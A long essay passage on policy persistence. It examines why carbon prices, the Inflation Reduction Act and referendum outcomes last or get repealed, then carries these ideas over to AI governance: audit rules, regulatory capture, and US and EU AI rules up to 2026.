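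The industrial price still faces opposition. Saskatchewan had paused its programme by November 2025 (BOE Report, 2025). A year later, Ontario moved to cut its industrial carbon charges by 800 million dollars after large power users complained about rising costs (Findlay, 2026, in *SCOOP*). The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, wants to scrap the industrial price too.

Carney defended it in December 2026 by pointing out that Alberta's premier, Danielle Smith, had agreed to it, according to Western Standard's *Carney defends climate agenda following passage of Bill C-39*. His strongest support thus came from a premier who had bargained for concessions, rather than from the clean firms that the theory expects to defend the policy. In October, the federal, provincial and territorial governments had held the first meeting of a working group on linking their carbon markets, according to Environment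 and Climate Change Canada's *Federal, provincial, and territorial governments launch working group to boost cooperation* (2026). Linked markets could give firms in several provinces a shared interest in keeping them.

The carbon price has survived, but Canada is not on course to meet its climate target. Carney expects emissions in 2030 to be about a quarter below their 2005 level, short of the targeted cut of 40 to 45 per cent, according to WPXI's *Carney concedes Canada will miss climate targets, shifts to investment-led plan*.

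### Is the refund the reason?

Canada offers an imperfect natural experiment. It adopted two carbon prices in the same year, and the one that rewarded cleaner firms lasted longer than the one that sent money to households. But the two prices differed in other ways that could also explain the result.

Drivers could see the price of petrol on a sign every day, but few voters know what a cement works pays for carbon. The consumer fuel charge affected almost everybody, while the industrial price applies to a limited number of large sites, which mostly pay only for emissions above a standard. Provinces also had more control over industrial pricing, and most designed their own systems, whereas Ottawa had imposed the fuel charge on several provinces that objected.

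Two provinces help distinguish these explanations. British Columbia ended its own consumer carbon tax on the same day as the federal charge, so provincial control was not enough to save the tax. Quebec has a permit market that includes fuel suppliers, who pass the cost on to drivers. The market has survived even though households receive no rebate like the federal one. Its survival suggests that visibility mattered a great deal, because the carbon price Quebec's drivers pay does not appear as a separate tax. However, Quebec's politics differ from those of the other provinces, and its market is linked to California's, which makes it harder to leave.

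### The Inflation Reduction Act

The United States tried to build a constituency for climate policy without a general carbon price. The Inflation Reduction Act, which Congress passed in August 2022 with no Republican votes, offered tax credits for clean power, electric cars, carbon capture and home improvements. It also paid factories for each battery, solar panel or wind turbine part they made in the country.

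Many supporters expected this investment to protect the law, especially because companies planned to build a large share of the new factories in Republican districts. There were signs that they were right. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their Speaker not to repeal the energy credits wholesale, warning that doing so would undermine projects already under construction. Four Republican senators made a similar appeal in April 2025. Coate and Morris had predicted that investment would have this effect.

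It only partly succeeded. President Trump signed a budget law on 4 July 2025 that removed or shortened many of the credits. Only two House Republicans voted against the law, and three of the four senators who had defended the credits voted for it.

| What the credit supports | After the 2025 law |
|---|---|
| Electric cars | Ended after September 2025 |
| Home insulation, heat pumps and household solar panels | Ended after December 2025 |
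| Wind and solar power | Only for projects that began construction by 4 July 2026 or are in service by the end of 2027 |
| Nuclear and geothermal power, and batteries for the grid | Full credit for projects that begin construction by the end of 2033 |
| Factories making solar and battery parts | Continues until the end of 2032, as originally planned |
| Factories making wind turbine parts | Ends after 2027 |
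| Carbon capture | Continues |

The law also denied several of the surviving credits to companies with close ties to China and some other countries.

The household credits ended soonest and several industries kept theirs, which fits the idea that concentrated interests defend themselves better. But wind and solar companies lost most of their future support, even though they were also organised and had a great deal at stake. Republicans had long been more hostile to wind and solar than to nuclear power or carbon capture, and they were looking for money to pay for tax cuts. The more people used the credits, the more the government could save by ending them, so the policy's success made it more attractive to cut. Sweden's refund avoids this problem because it costs the treasury nothing.

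Congress could also end support for future wind farms without taking it from existing ones. A wind farm that already qualified for the production credit could still collect it for ten years, so its owner had less reason to fight than the firm in Coate and Morris's model, whose investment lost value as soon as the tariff ended. A late change to the bill also spared many planned projects by giving developers a year to begin construction. The developers with the most to lose had projects that were further off, in which they had invested the least.

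### Concentrated benefits and time

Household rebates did not create a constituency strong enough to save Canada's consumer carbon charge, and there is little sign that they created one in Switzerland. The Swiss tax has survived anyway, so a policy can last without voters who support it for its benefits, as long as its costs do not anger them. But the Swiss government lost the referendum when it needed active support for a higher tax.

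Concentrated benefits seem to do more to keep a policy in place, provided that the beneficiaries would lose them if the policy ended. In Sweden, a clean plant's refund comes from the charge and would stop with it. In Australia, households kept their compensation after repeal, and in the United States, owners of completed wind farms kept their credits. A government can thus reduce resistance to repeal by letting people keep the benefits they already have.

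Australia's carbon price lasted two years, and the full Inflation Reduction Act lasted less than three. In each case, a single election brought in a government that opposed the policy while many of the investments it had encouraged were still only planned. A large factory or power project can take more than three years to approve and build. Sweden's plants, by contrast, could benefit as soon as the refunds began, and many could cut emissions by adjusting equipment they already had.

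Canada's consumer carbon charge lasted six years, and more time would not necessarily have saved it. Families didn't have to buy or build anything that depended on future rebates, so their stake in the policy did not necessarily grow over time, while the charge rose almost every year.

Sweden's success is also the easiest to explain without policy feedback. Its charge affects a few hundred plants and has never been the main issue in a national election, whereas the Australian, Canadian and American policies became symbols of the parties that introduced them. Because the four policies were chosen with their outcomes already known, comparing them cannot show how much of the difference in outcomes came from their design.

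## Measuring how long policies last, 2008 to 2026

To avoid choosing cases by their outcomes, researchers can pick a whole class of policies and trace what became of each one. In *After Enactment* (2010), the political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed all 2,059 programmes that the American federal government set up between 1971 and 2003. According to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, they found high rates of cuts, changes and eliminations. This contradicted the old belief that programmes hardly ever end.

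Programmes were more likely to suffer when control of Congress switched parties, and an unusual number ended in Ronald Reagan's first year as president. Because the danger comes in bursts, one election may threaten all of a government's reforms, so a government that passes ten cannot assume that a few will survive by luck.

In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) found similar bursts among the 89 major repeals by Congress that they counted between 1877 and 2012, an average of about two every three years. Repeals became much more common when the majority party was united, and when it had just returned to power after a long time in the minority, as the Republicans did after the 1994 election. To work out a law's chance of repeal from the count, we would need to know how many major laws were in force. The chance would be about 1 per cent a year if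 there were typically 65, but only about 0.1 per cent if there were 650.

Congress can also change a law without repealing it. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied how soon Congress amended significant laws. They found that laws were less durable if a diverse coalition had written them, for example when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency. Strong, unified coalitions were better able to protect what they had passed. This casts doubt on the common advice to seek support from both parties so that a law will last. But the finding holds only on average. The Inflation Reduction Act passed without any Republican votes and lost many of its credits within three years. Maltzman and Shipan also found that later political conditions and court decisions affect a law's chances of lasting.

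Their measure counts any amendment as the end of the original bargain, whether it strengthened or weakened the law. By this measure, Social Security's original bargain ended in 1939, when Congress made its pensions more generous.

### From a yearly risk to a lifetime

If a policy has the same chance *q* of ending every year, its chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *q*)ᵗ, and its average life is about 1/*q* years. At 1 per cent a year, half of policies are gone after 69 years and 37 per cent survive a century. At 5 per cent, half are gone within 14 years and fewer than 1 per cent survive a century. A small error in the yearly rate therefore leads to a very large error in the estimated share of policies that survive a century.

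The yearly rate may also change as policies age. Suppose a parliament passes 100 laws. Half are fragile, with a 10 per cent chance of repeal each year, and half are sturdy, with a 0.2 per cent chance. After ten years, an analyst who cannot tell them apart finds 66 left, calculates a repeal rate of 4 per cent a year, and assumes that the rate will stay the same.

| Years after passage | Laws she expects to find | Laws actually left |
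|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 66 |
| 50 | 13 | 45 |
| 100 | 2 | 41 |

Her forecast is perfect for the first decade but wrong by a factor of about twenty for the century. By the fiftieth year, nearly all the fragile laws have been repealed, and the repeal rate among the rest is below 0.3 per cent.

The overall repeal rate in this example fell only because the fragile laws were repealed first. No individual law became less likely to be repealed as it aged. A falling repeal rate is therefore weak evidence of self-reinforcing feedback, which would have to make the same law harder to repeal over time.

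### Votes that could have gone either way

Survival figures also cannot show whether passing a policy made any difference, since the policy might have been adopted later anyway. Suppose many states vote on banning roadside billboards. Each year, a state with a ban has a 1 per cent chance of dropping it, and a state without one has a 3 per cent chance of adopting it. After a century, about 75 per cent of the states that first voted yes have a ban, as do about 74 per cent of those that first voted no. The first vote makes little difference by then, although the 75 per cent figure alone would suggest strong persistence. The gap between the two groups shrinks by 4 per cent a year, the sum of the two rates, so half the effect of the first vote is gone after 17 years.

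To measure the effect of passing a policy, we need to know what happened where it failed. Comparing all the policies that passed with all those that failed would be misleading, because popular policies are more likely both to pass and to stay in place. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff avoided this problem in *Persistence in Policy: Evidence from Close Votes* (2023) by comparing American state referendums that barely passed with ones that barely failed.

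A measure that wins 50.3 per cent of the vote is about as popular as one that wins 49.7 per cent, and bad weather in one city might have reversed either result. If campaigners cannot push a result just over the threshold, measures that narrowly pass and those that narrowly fail should be alike on average in everything except whether they became law. Any later difference between the two groups must then result from passage. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. They estimate how the outcome varies with the vote share on each side of the threshold, then measure the jump at the threshold.

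Freitas-Groff traced the history of more than 800 state policies put to close votes since 1900, all within 2.5 percentage points of the share needed to pass. According to his abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), passing raised a policy's chance of being in force by over 40 percentage points after 20, 40 and 100 years. A century after the vote, just under 80 per cent of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that had barely failed.

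The gap between measures that passed and measures that failed was 100 points on the day of the vote and later shrank by about 60 points. Roughly two thirds of that change came from failed measures that passed later, mostly in the first few years or decades, and one third came from the loss of policies that had passed. Trying again soon is often worthwhile for a reformer who narrowly loses.

### Why the policies stayed

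Freitas-Groff found no evidence that people changed their minds once a policy was in force, or that policies built their own support over time. He attributes persistence to a loss of interest after the vote, which he set out in a game-theoretic model. Stanford IRiSS's summary, *Zach Freitas-Groff*, describes this as "time-varying political interest".

In that model, putting a question on the ballot takes money and effort, and people do it when interest in the question is unusually high. Suppose a repeal campaign costs 5 million dollars. The losing side might value repeal at 8 million in the year of the vote, but it has just lost. Ten years later its members care about other things and would pay only 2 million, so nobody starts the campaign, even if most voters would now support repeal. Supporters of a failed measure lose interest in the same way. Policies can therefore stay in force, or remain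 unadopted, for reasons that have little to do with what voters currently want.

This is inertia rather than feedback, and it seriously challenges the idea that policies last because they create constituencies. Some of the other results also support inertia. Policies persisted somewhat less if they directly affected many people or had received a lot of news coverage before the election season. Persistence varied little with a policy's topic, its political leaning, Freitas-Groff's rating of its importance, or official forecasts of its effect on the budget.

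Opponents of the climate policies in Australia, Canada and the United States, however, had strong reasons to keep public attention on them, so people were unlikely to forget them. The inertia that protects an ordinary state law therefore may not protect a carbon tax. Feedback may matter most for the minority of policies that stay controversial, and an average over hundreds of referendums could easily miss that effect.

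### What close votes leave out

Close votes are most informative about policies with divided support. *Structural Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) notes that, in votes on school spending, districts with decisive results may differ systematically from those near the threshold, so the effect of a narrow win may not hold for them. In a simulation by Freitas-Groff, the effect of passing, measured a century later, was about a quarter smaller for policies with more than 55 per cent support, because such policies were more likely to pass eventually anyway.

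Repeated votes also complicate the measurement. *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (2023) explains that a later difference between two school districts may reflect spending that voters approved in subsequent referendums as well as in the first. Freitas-Groff's 40-point gap likewise reflects later attempts by campaigners who lost. When he used a method that tries to remove the effect of those attempts, his estimate rose to about 60 points. That figure is closer to what a campaign achieves if nobody else would have taken up its cause, but it depends on the assumption that a second or third attempt has the same effect as the first.

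He also looked at laws passed by Congress and state legislatures, and at referendums in other countries. These samples were much smaller and covered shorter periods, but the pattern was similar. The effect seemed weaker where politicians could bargain over the details. Proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a milder form, and the result for taxes was similar.

Freitas-Groff's findings seem to show more persistence than those of Berry, Burden and Howell, but the two studies measure different things. Many federal programmes need new money from Congress every year, which gives opponents a regular chance to cut them, while a state law usually stays until somebody acts against it. Freitas-Groff also counted a policy as in place if a version of it was still in force. Berry, Burden and Howell had no comparison group of programmes that Congress had narrowly rejected.

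### Beyond the first century

Freitas-Groff estimates that the effect has a half-life of about 50 years, but it fades more slowly with age. About 40 points are left after a century, compared with the 25 that would be left if the effect kept halving every 50 years. He therefore expects passing a policy to add at least 100 years, on average, to its time in force.

Much of that total comes from years the data don't cover. By his rounded figures, the effect adds about 58 extra years in the first century. Later centuries add about 90 more if the effect keeps fading at the slow rate of the second half-century, or about 29 if it fades at the faster early rate. No referendum in the sample is old enough for us to know which rate is right.

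The philosopher Christian Tarsney examined how such uncertainty affects plans for the far future in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should often decide what we do now. In Tarsney's model, an action makes it more likely that the world is in a better state instead of a worse one. Later, unrelated events, which he calls exogenous nullifying events, can then put the world in either state regardless of the action.

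Both good and bad events can cancel an action's effect. A war might end a country's ban on a dangerous chemical, or a cheap substitute might replace the chemical everywhere. In either case, it no longer matters whether the country passed the ban. If such events occur at a constant yearly rate *r*, the chance that the action still makes a difference after *t* years is exp(−*rt*), and the difference lasts 1/*r* years on average.

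Nobody knows *r*. Suppose we think it equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent a year. The effect lasts 100 years on average in the first case and 10,000 in the second, for an overall average of 5,050 years. Almost all of that comes from the second case. Tarsney concluded that the argument for trying to influence the far future may survive his challenge, but may depend on minuscule probabilities of enormous benefits.

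A century of records is of little help in estimating rates this low. At 0.1 per cent a year, 90 per cent of effects survive a century, and at 0.01 per cent, 99 per cent do. These rates are hard to tell apart in a sample of a few hundred policies, although the lower one implies an average life ten times as long. Legal records also miss some nullifying events, because a ban can remain law long after the substitute has made it pointless.

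### Studies that reach back centuries

Some economists claim to have found effects that lasted much longer. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, for example, reported in 2012 that German towns which attacked their Jewish residents during the Black Death were more antisemitic in the 1920s and 1930s. Such studies usually compare many places and test whether a feature of their distant past predicts something about them now.

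Morgan Kelly argued in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that many of these results could be coincidences, because neighbouring places tend to resemble each other in many ways. In a sample of 50 mountain towns and 50 towns on a plain, monasteries will appear to predict poverty if the mountain towns had more of them in 1300 and have lower incomes today. But the sample contains something closer to two observations than 100, one for each region, so almost any old difference between the regions would seem to predict almost any modern one.

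Kelly tested 27 studies from leading journals by replacing the historical variable with artificial noise, generated so that nearby places had similar values. In most of the studies, the noise often explained the modern outcome better than the real history did. Their impressive statistics are therefore poor evidence for their claims, though the claims may still be true.

Voth reviewed the field in *Persistence: Myth and Mystery* (2021). Even where a link between past and present is real, researchers still have to explain how it lasted through wars, migration and changes of government. Most of these studies concern culture and economic development, so even if they were all right, they would provide little evidence about how long a law lasts.

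### Which horizons the data support

There is good evidence that a narrow vote can still decide whether a policy is in force 20 or 40 years later. The evidence is weaker at 100 years, because Freitas-Groff could observe policies at that age only for votes held before 1924. American states have also had unusually stable institutions since 1900. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* covers all independent states since 1789 and finds that a typical constitution has lasted less than twenty years. Ordinary laws can outlive a constitution, but a policy is less likely to last a century in a country that keeps replacing its constitution. Beyond 100 years, estimates depend on assumptions about rates that nobody has measured.

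All these studies measure whether a policy still exists, which may be a poor guide to whether it is achieving its purpose. A survival study would count the Affordable Care Act as a success, even though Congress or the courts have repealed or cut back major provisions, which Scheffler (2024) calls the law's "ghosts." Some never took effect, such as a tax on expensive employer health plans that Congress repealed in 2019. Scheffler argues that the law is now far more modest in several respects than the one President Obama signed, partly because of trade-offs between getting it passed and making it hard to undo.

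## The idea carried over to advanced AI, 2019 to 2026

Robert Lempert, a co-author of the carbon-pricing model, took up similar questions about artificial intelligence in *Bezos World or Levelers* (2019). He asked how people might use AI to create fundamentally different societies, and how algorithms with different goals from today's might make one of those societies possible. He complained that much of the policy debate was limited to extrapolating current trends and managing their drawbacks.

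### AI that spreads power

Later that year Lempert, the law professor Edward Parson and four others considered what would make such a change last (Parson, Lempert and colleagues, 2019). Their paper, *Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?*, began with the early supporters of market capitalism, who expected it to make people more equal as well as freer. But industrial economies of scale then concentrated wealth, and it took competition law and trade unions to restore some balance.

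Parson and colleagues used the Collingridge paradox to explain why a government can struggle to steer a new technology. Early on, the government doesn't know what effects the technology will have. By the time it knows, people who profit from the technology have become powerful enough to resist control. A technology can therefore gain a constituency even without a policy that supports it. Parson and colleagues regarded this as a persistent difficulty rather than proof that governments always act too early or too late.

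They proposed building AI systems that serve their users instead of the companies selling them. For example, a ride-hailing company's software is designed to serve the company's interests. Drivers could form a collective with its own AI system, which would negotiate with several such companies on their behalf.

Parson and colleagues expected established companies to fight back, perhaps by offering attractive systems at a loss until the newcomers failed. The newcomers' systems would also have to survive after the novelty wore off and their first supporters lost enthusiasm. They could earn money from subscriptions or disclosed fees, or their users could own them as a cooperative.

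Parson and colleagues also suggested a company that would compete as aggressively as any other for a few years but be bound to license its technology for free afterwards. A new kind of intellectual property right could make this commitment impossible to escape. They worried that investors would otherwise turn the new systems into another centre of concentrated power. They cited OpenAI as a warning, because it had adopted a for-profit structure after failing to raise enough capital as a non-profit.

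These ideas came from two days of discussion, and Parson and colleagues called them speculative. The ideas relied mostly on private action, with laws on data ownership and competition as possible support. Parson and colleagues wanted to sustain a social change more than a particular law, and they did not estimate how many users it would need to survive a price war.

### Working back from 2045

In June 2024 RAND and the Long Run Institute held a one-day workshop in Washington on how AI might lead to a good future. RAND published the proceedings in April 2025 as *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025). The proceedings describe a method called backcasting, in which people start from a future they want and work out how society could have reached it.

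The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists, executive branch staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. They split into two groups, each with a different picture of 2045. In one, robots do more than 95 per cent of daily tasks, the world economy has grown twentyfold, and billions of people help make public decisions through an open-source AI tool. In the other, people with AI enhancements live peacefully alongside people without them, and everyone works about ten hours a week.

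Each group imagined that it had written a best-selling book in 2045 about how this future came about, and a journalist interviewed the groups about their books. Over lunch, historians presented three cases from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries: machines that replaced workers, the investment booms and crashes that accompanied technologies such as electricity, and the rise of monopolies. The groups then revised their accounts.

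In the morning the participants mostly questioned the scenarios. In the afternoon they talked more broadly about which institutions would need to change. Lempert and colleagues thought the history had helped, but they had not formally evaluated its effect, and a morning spent on the subject might have broadened the discussion anyway. Most of the participants already had ties to RAND or the Long Run Institute, and the organisers had written or adapted the scenarios for them. For future workshops, Lempert and colleagues recommended including a wider range of participants and comparing groups that receive historical cases with groups that don't.

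The participants' worries about regulation relate most directly to policy persistence. They recalled that large companies had proposed licensing schemes after scientists warned of existential risks from AI in the early 2020s. Some of these proposals looked like attempts at regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The participants thought governments might find capture hard to resist because they had few sources of up-to-date technical advice outside the large companies.

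Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a later workshop of 46 leaders from AI companies, trade unions and other organisations. They looked for actions worth taking in 2026 under either of two possible futures, such as using taxes and public purchasing to share the wealth from AI. Even if an action is useful in both futures, the next government may have no reason to continue it.

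### Acting early and in the right order

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) approached the question of timing through complexity theory, the study of systems whose many parts interact in ways that are hard to predict. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, they argued that the case for strong intervention can weaken as evidence accumulates, because the intervention may no longer work by then. Closing a border, for example, does more good before a disease has spread than after.

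They also argued that the costs of delay often multiply, while the costs of precaution often add up. Suppose a fault in a widely used AI system causes 1 million dollars of damage, and the total doubles every month. After six months it is 64 million dollars. Over the same period, a precaution at 2 million a month would have cost 12 million. If the precaution would certainly have prevented the damage, it was worth buying if the chance of the fault was above about 19 per cent. The case for acting early therefore depends on how likely the harm is, which regulators may not know.

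Kolt and colleagues want rules that come early and can adapt. They compared four frameworks, from the United States, China and the European Union, and found that all of them could change but none specified what information would trigger a change, so none was a full adaptive policy. They saw some advantage in this vagueness, since nobody can list every contingency in advance. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) favours more commitment beforehand, with agreed warning signs and planned responses. It also proposes robust decision making, a method Lempert has long used, which looks for choices that work acceptably across many possible futures.

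Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that the order of interventions matters because early measures can lock a system into a path that is hard to correct with later regulation. In his hypothetical example, a regulator requires audits of high-risk AI systems used for hiring or lending. Companies respond by splitting each system into parts, none of which counts as high-risk by itself. Small companies that cannot afford to do this leave the market. The audits show good compliance, but the discrimination they were supposed to prevent continues in a less visible form.

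Paz calls this a realistic pattern, but his white paper contains no data on how often it happens and does not propose a particular order of measures. His advice also contains a tension, because he wants policies that governments can easily revise or withdraw, and an early measure that is easy to withdraw may do little to shape later policy.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise concluded that early policy choices shape long-term outcomes, and used the history of the internet to argue that the chance to set effective rules may pass. The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) disputed the draft's historical account and its case for acting before harm occurs. It argued that lawmakers should regulate particular uses of AI rather than advanced models.

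None of these works explains who would defend an AI rule against a hostile government. The model by Isley and colleagues also seems to have no well-known counterpart in which AI companies invest, grow and lobby over the rules that govern them. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) comes fairly close. It presents a mathematical model of governments that inherit their predecessors' procedures for using AI, but it concerns officials who learn to exploit those procedures rather than companies that lobby over regulation.

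### Who would defend an AI rule?

Applying policy feedback to AI therefore means reasoning by analogy from carbon prices, airlines and pensions. Research on these cases can suggest what to look for, but it does not show that AI politics will work the same way.

A constituency for AI safety rules could include companies that test AI systems, protect them from theft or insure their users. Hospitals and banks might also support the rules if they relied on them to judge which products were safe to buy. The public would gain from fewer accidents, but most people would have little reason to lobby for the rules, just as most people have little reason to lobby for cleaner air. A developer would gain only if the rules hurt its rivals more, or if customers paid extra for a product that complied.

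Developers might spend heavily on compliance without becoming supporters. Suppose a rule requires a company to spend 30 million dollars on a system for recording how it trains its models, and then 5 million a year to run it. Repeal would save the company the 30 million dollars as well as the running costs if it came before the system was built, but only the running costs afterwards. Once the system is built, the company therefore has less reason to fight the rule but still no reason to want it. The firm in Coate and Morris's model did have a reason to want the tariff, because its investment earned money only while the tariff lasted.

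Some safety spending would happen even without laws requiring it. Developers have their own reasons to protect valuable models from theft, so a secure data centre would be weak evidence that a security law had changed a developer's plans. The largest investments in AI are in computing power and more capable models, and people who have paid for these will often want fewer restrictions on their use.

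Standards and skills could accumulate as they did around the QWERTY keyboard. If a law named one method of testing AI systems, universities could teach it, software companies could build tools for it, and buyers could write it into contracts. Each of these steps would make the method more useful to everyone else. People might then keep using the method even after AI had changed so much that it no longer caught the main dangers. Kolt and colleagues note that progress in AI has already made several well-known tests obsolete.

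As with emissions limits, opponents of a rule would probably organise before the companies that would profit from it existed. Start-ups and people who publish their models for anyone to use could object that they lacked the staff to comply. Investors could join them, as could officials who feared falling behind another country.

### A yearly audit

These forces could work against each other. In a hypothetical example, a government requires every developer of highly capable AI to pay an outside firm to audit its systems once a year. Real proposals are more complicated, and all the figures here are made up.

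In the first year there are few qualified auditors, and the rule's costs are much easier to see than its benefits. To meet the new demand, audit firms hire specialists and build testing tools that have little other use, so after several years they have a great deal to lose from repeal. By then, insurers have begun to base their prices on audit reports, and some hospitals refuse to buy an AI system without one. If the rule were about to expire, all of these groups might lobby to renew it.

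The largest developer might join them. Suppose an audit costs every company 20 million dollars, regardless of size. A developer with annual sales of 4 billion can easily afford this, but ten small developers with sales of 60 million each would have to spend a third of their income on it. If five of them close and half of their combined 300 million dollars in sales goes to the large developer, a 20 per cent profit on those sales would bring it 30 million dollars, more than the audit costs.

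| Effect on the large developer each year | Every developer needs an audit | Small developers are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of its audit | $20 million | $20 million |
| Profit from customers of closed rivals | $30 million | $0 |
| Overall effect | Gains $10 million | Loses $20 million |

Exempting small developers would remove a group of determined opponents and keep the market more competitive, but it would also take away the large developer's reason to support the rule. Parson and colleagues observed that fixed regulatory costs tend to favour large organisations, and Paz's hypothetical example has the same result. Neither measures the effect for AI audits, and in other markets the customers of companies that closed might go elsewhere.

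The auditors' independence is another weak point. There are so few large AI developers that an audit firm may depend heavily on each client. A firm with five clients of equal size loses a fifth of its income if one leaves, so an unhappy client could put strong pressure on its auditor to soften a report. Other auditors might offer a more lenient audit to win the business.

A captured audit could last longer than an honest one because auditors would keep their fees, developers would pass without changing much, and ministers could point to the audits as proof that they had acted. The rule's text would stay in place while the rule became less strict in practice, and its constituency might even grow because developers would no longer oppose it.

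The regulator could choose the auditors itself and pay them from a levy on developers, so that no developer could threaten to switch auditors. The auditors would still prefer the tests they already knew and might resist new ones that made their tools worthless. The regulator would need its own experts to overrule them, and participants in the RAND workshop doubted that governments could attract such experts.

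Other feedback could undermine even a well-run rule. If the audits prevent accidents, voters will not notice, but developers will still have to pay the fee every year. If an audit delays a new product by six weeks, the developer can calculate its lost sales and show the figure to legislators. Small developers that cannot afford the fee can win sympathy by saying it is forcing them to close. If a government that opposes the rule takes office in the second year, most of the auditors, insurers and buyers who might have defended the rule would not yet depend on it.

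If a developer had a serious accident just after passing its audit, legislators might demand stricter audits or conclude that audits were useless. Jacobs and Weaver's work suggests that even an unpopular audit rule might survive if nobody had a workable alternative.

### Where the climate comparison breaks down

In climate policy, the cleaner product often comes from a different company than the polluting one. A solar firm gains when a coal plant closes, so it can lobby for a higher carbon price without hurting its own business. In AI, the company with the best safety team may also be building the most dangerous systems. A strict rule would reward one part of that company and restrict another, so the company might oppose it.

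Harm from AI also has no agreed unit of measurement. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever factory emits it, so a government can base both a charge and a refund on emissions. Suppose one AI developer has 100 million users and reports 20 serious failures in a year, while another has 1 million users and reports two. The second reports ten times as many per user, but the first developer's failures may be worse, or the second may look for failures more carefully. A refund based on these reports would reward companies for not looking for failures.

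Governments could instead base their rules on the amount of computing used to train a model, which is easier to measure. But Kolt and colleagues cite an estimate that this amount grew four- to fivefold a year on average between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, a rule that started at ten times the typical amount would cover a typical model within two years. Unlike a fixed carbon charge, which inflation slowly weakens, a fixed computing threshold can quickly bring new companies under a rule and give them a reason to oppose it. It can also fail to cover a dangerous model if developers learn to train it with less computing.

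This speed makes it harder for a constituency to form. A factory that takes three years to approve and build can still suit the carbon price that encouraged it. Over three years at the same rate, the computing used to train AI models would grow 64- to 125-fold, and an auditor's tools might be out of date before they pay for themselves. Firms that expect the tests to change frequently may avoid specialised investment, leaving the rule with fewer defenders.

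Advanced AI also has only a few leading developers, whereas RAND's model and Sweden's charge both involved hundreds of firms or plants. A regulator can watch a handful of companies more closely, but those companies can also organise more easily, and the balance of lobbying may shift if one of them changes its position. A Swedish-style refund would also work badly, because a dominant company would get back much of what it paid. The industry may not stay so concentrated. Lempert and colleagues noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that useful AI tools might need much less capital than people had assumed.

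Rivalry between states gives opponents of AI rules an argument that opponents of carbon prices lack. Australia could protect its exporters with free permits, but a government that fears losing a military advantage has no similar remedy. The RAND workshop's participants thought international cooperation could keep rules from fragmenting, but acknowledged that current politics favoured bilateral agreements. If two rival governments both adopted an audit rule, each would have a reason to keep it as long as the other did, but each would need a way to check that the other's audits were real.

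Climate is only one possible comparison. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that international controls like those on nuclear technology may suit AI if it poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. If AI is dangerous but easy to obtain, he considers the rules for genetic engineering a better model. A yearly audit of a few large developers fits the first situation much better, because in the second, many of the people able to cause harm would never hire an auditor.

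## AI rules made, weakened and undone, 2023 to 2026

Governments and companies have been making rules for advanced AI since 2023. Some of these rules have already faced a hostile president, a missed deadline or a change of mind. The table compares five cases as they stood in early December 2026.

| Case | What it required | Who gained | What people invested because of it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
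| US executive order (October 2023) | Reports on the largest models and their safety tests | Government offices with new staff and tasks | Expertise inside government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but its testing office survived |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Safeguards for high-risk uses and for general-purpose models | Regulators, and firms that check compliance | Compliance work, though technical standards came late | The EU delayed the high-risk duties and began enforcing the model rules |
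| State laws (2024 to 2026) | Safety plans and incident reports, with audits in Illinois from 2028 | Possibly auditors | Probably little so far | Congress has not overridden them, but Colorado replaced its own |
| Anthropic's pause pledge (2023) | A halt to development if safeguards were inadequate | The public, which could not enforce it | Anthropic's own safety work | Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 |
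| White House accord (September 2026) | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Possibly auditors | Too early to tell | Still in place, with no legal force |

The American tax reform of 1986 still had its low top rate three years after it passed, but Congress later raised it. AI rules made since 2023 that look secure in 2026 may not last either.

### An order that one president could revoke

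President Joe Biden's executive order told developers to inform the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. It also gave federal agencies many tasks and led them to appoint chief AI officers. President Trump revoked the order on the day he took office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

A president can issue such an order without Congress, and the next president can revoke it the same way. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that AI rules are fragile when they depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the executive branch. Biden's policy relied heavily on voluntary commitments, reports to agencies, purchasing guidance and experts in bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Few people outside the government had an obvious reason to defend it, and even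 a developer that had set up a reporting system saved money when it could stop filing reports.

Some of what Biden's government started outlasted the order. In November 2023 the Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute to test models. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In June 2026 the centre was still working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Agencies also kept their chief AI officers. The order's computing threshold reappeared in a House bill of July 2026, which covers developers training models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

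The order and its legal duties are gone, but part of its policy direction remains. The centre may have survived because it cost little and was useful to both sides. Developers could consult government experts on weapons and security, and the government could learn what new models could do. But developers take part voluntarily, so the testing could stop if either side lost interest.

Asterisk recommends putting such functions into statute and giving people recourse when an administration is unwilling to act. Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, for example, an employee who suffered retaliation could go to federal court if the Labor Department had not decided the case within 180 days. But a statute may not be enough if Congress withdraws the money, as it did in 1995 when it stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, a source of independent technical advice it had created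 in 1972. Asterisk also recommends that Congress restore or replace that office.

### The European Union's AI Act

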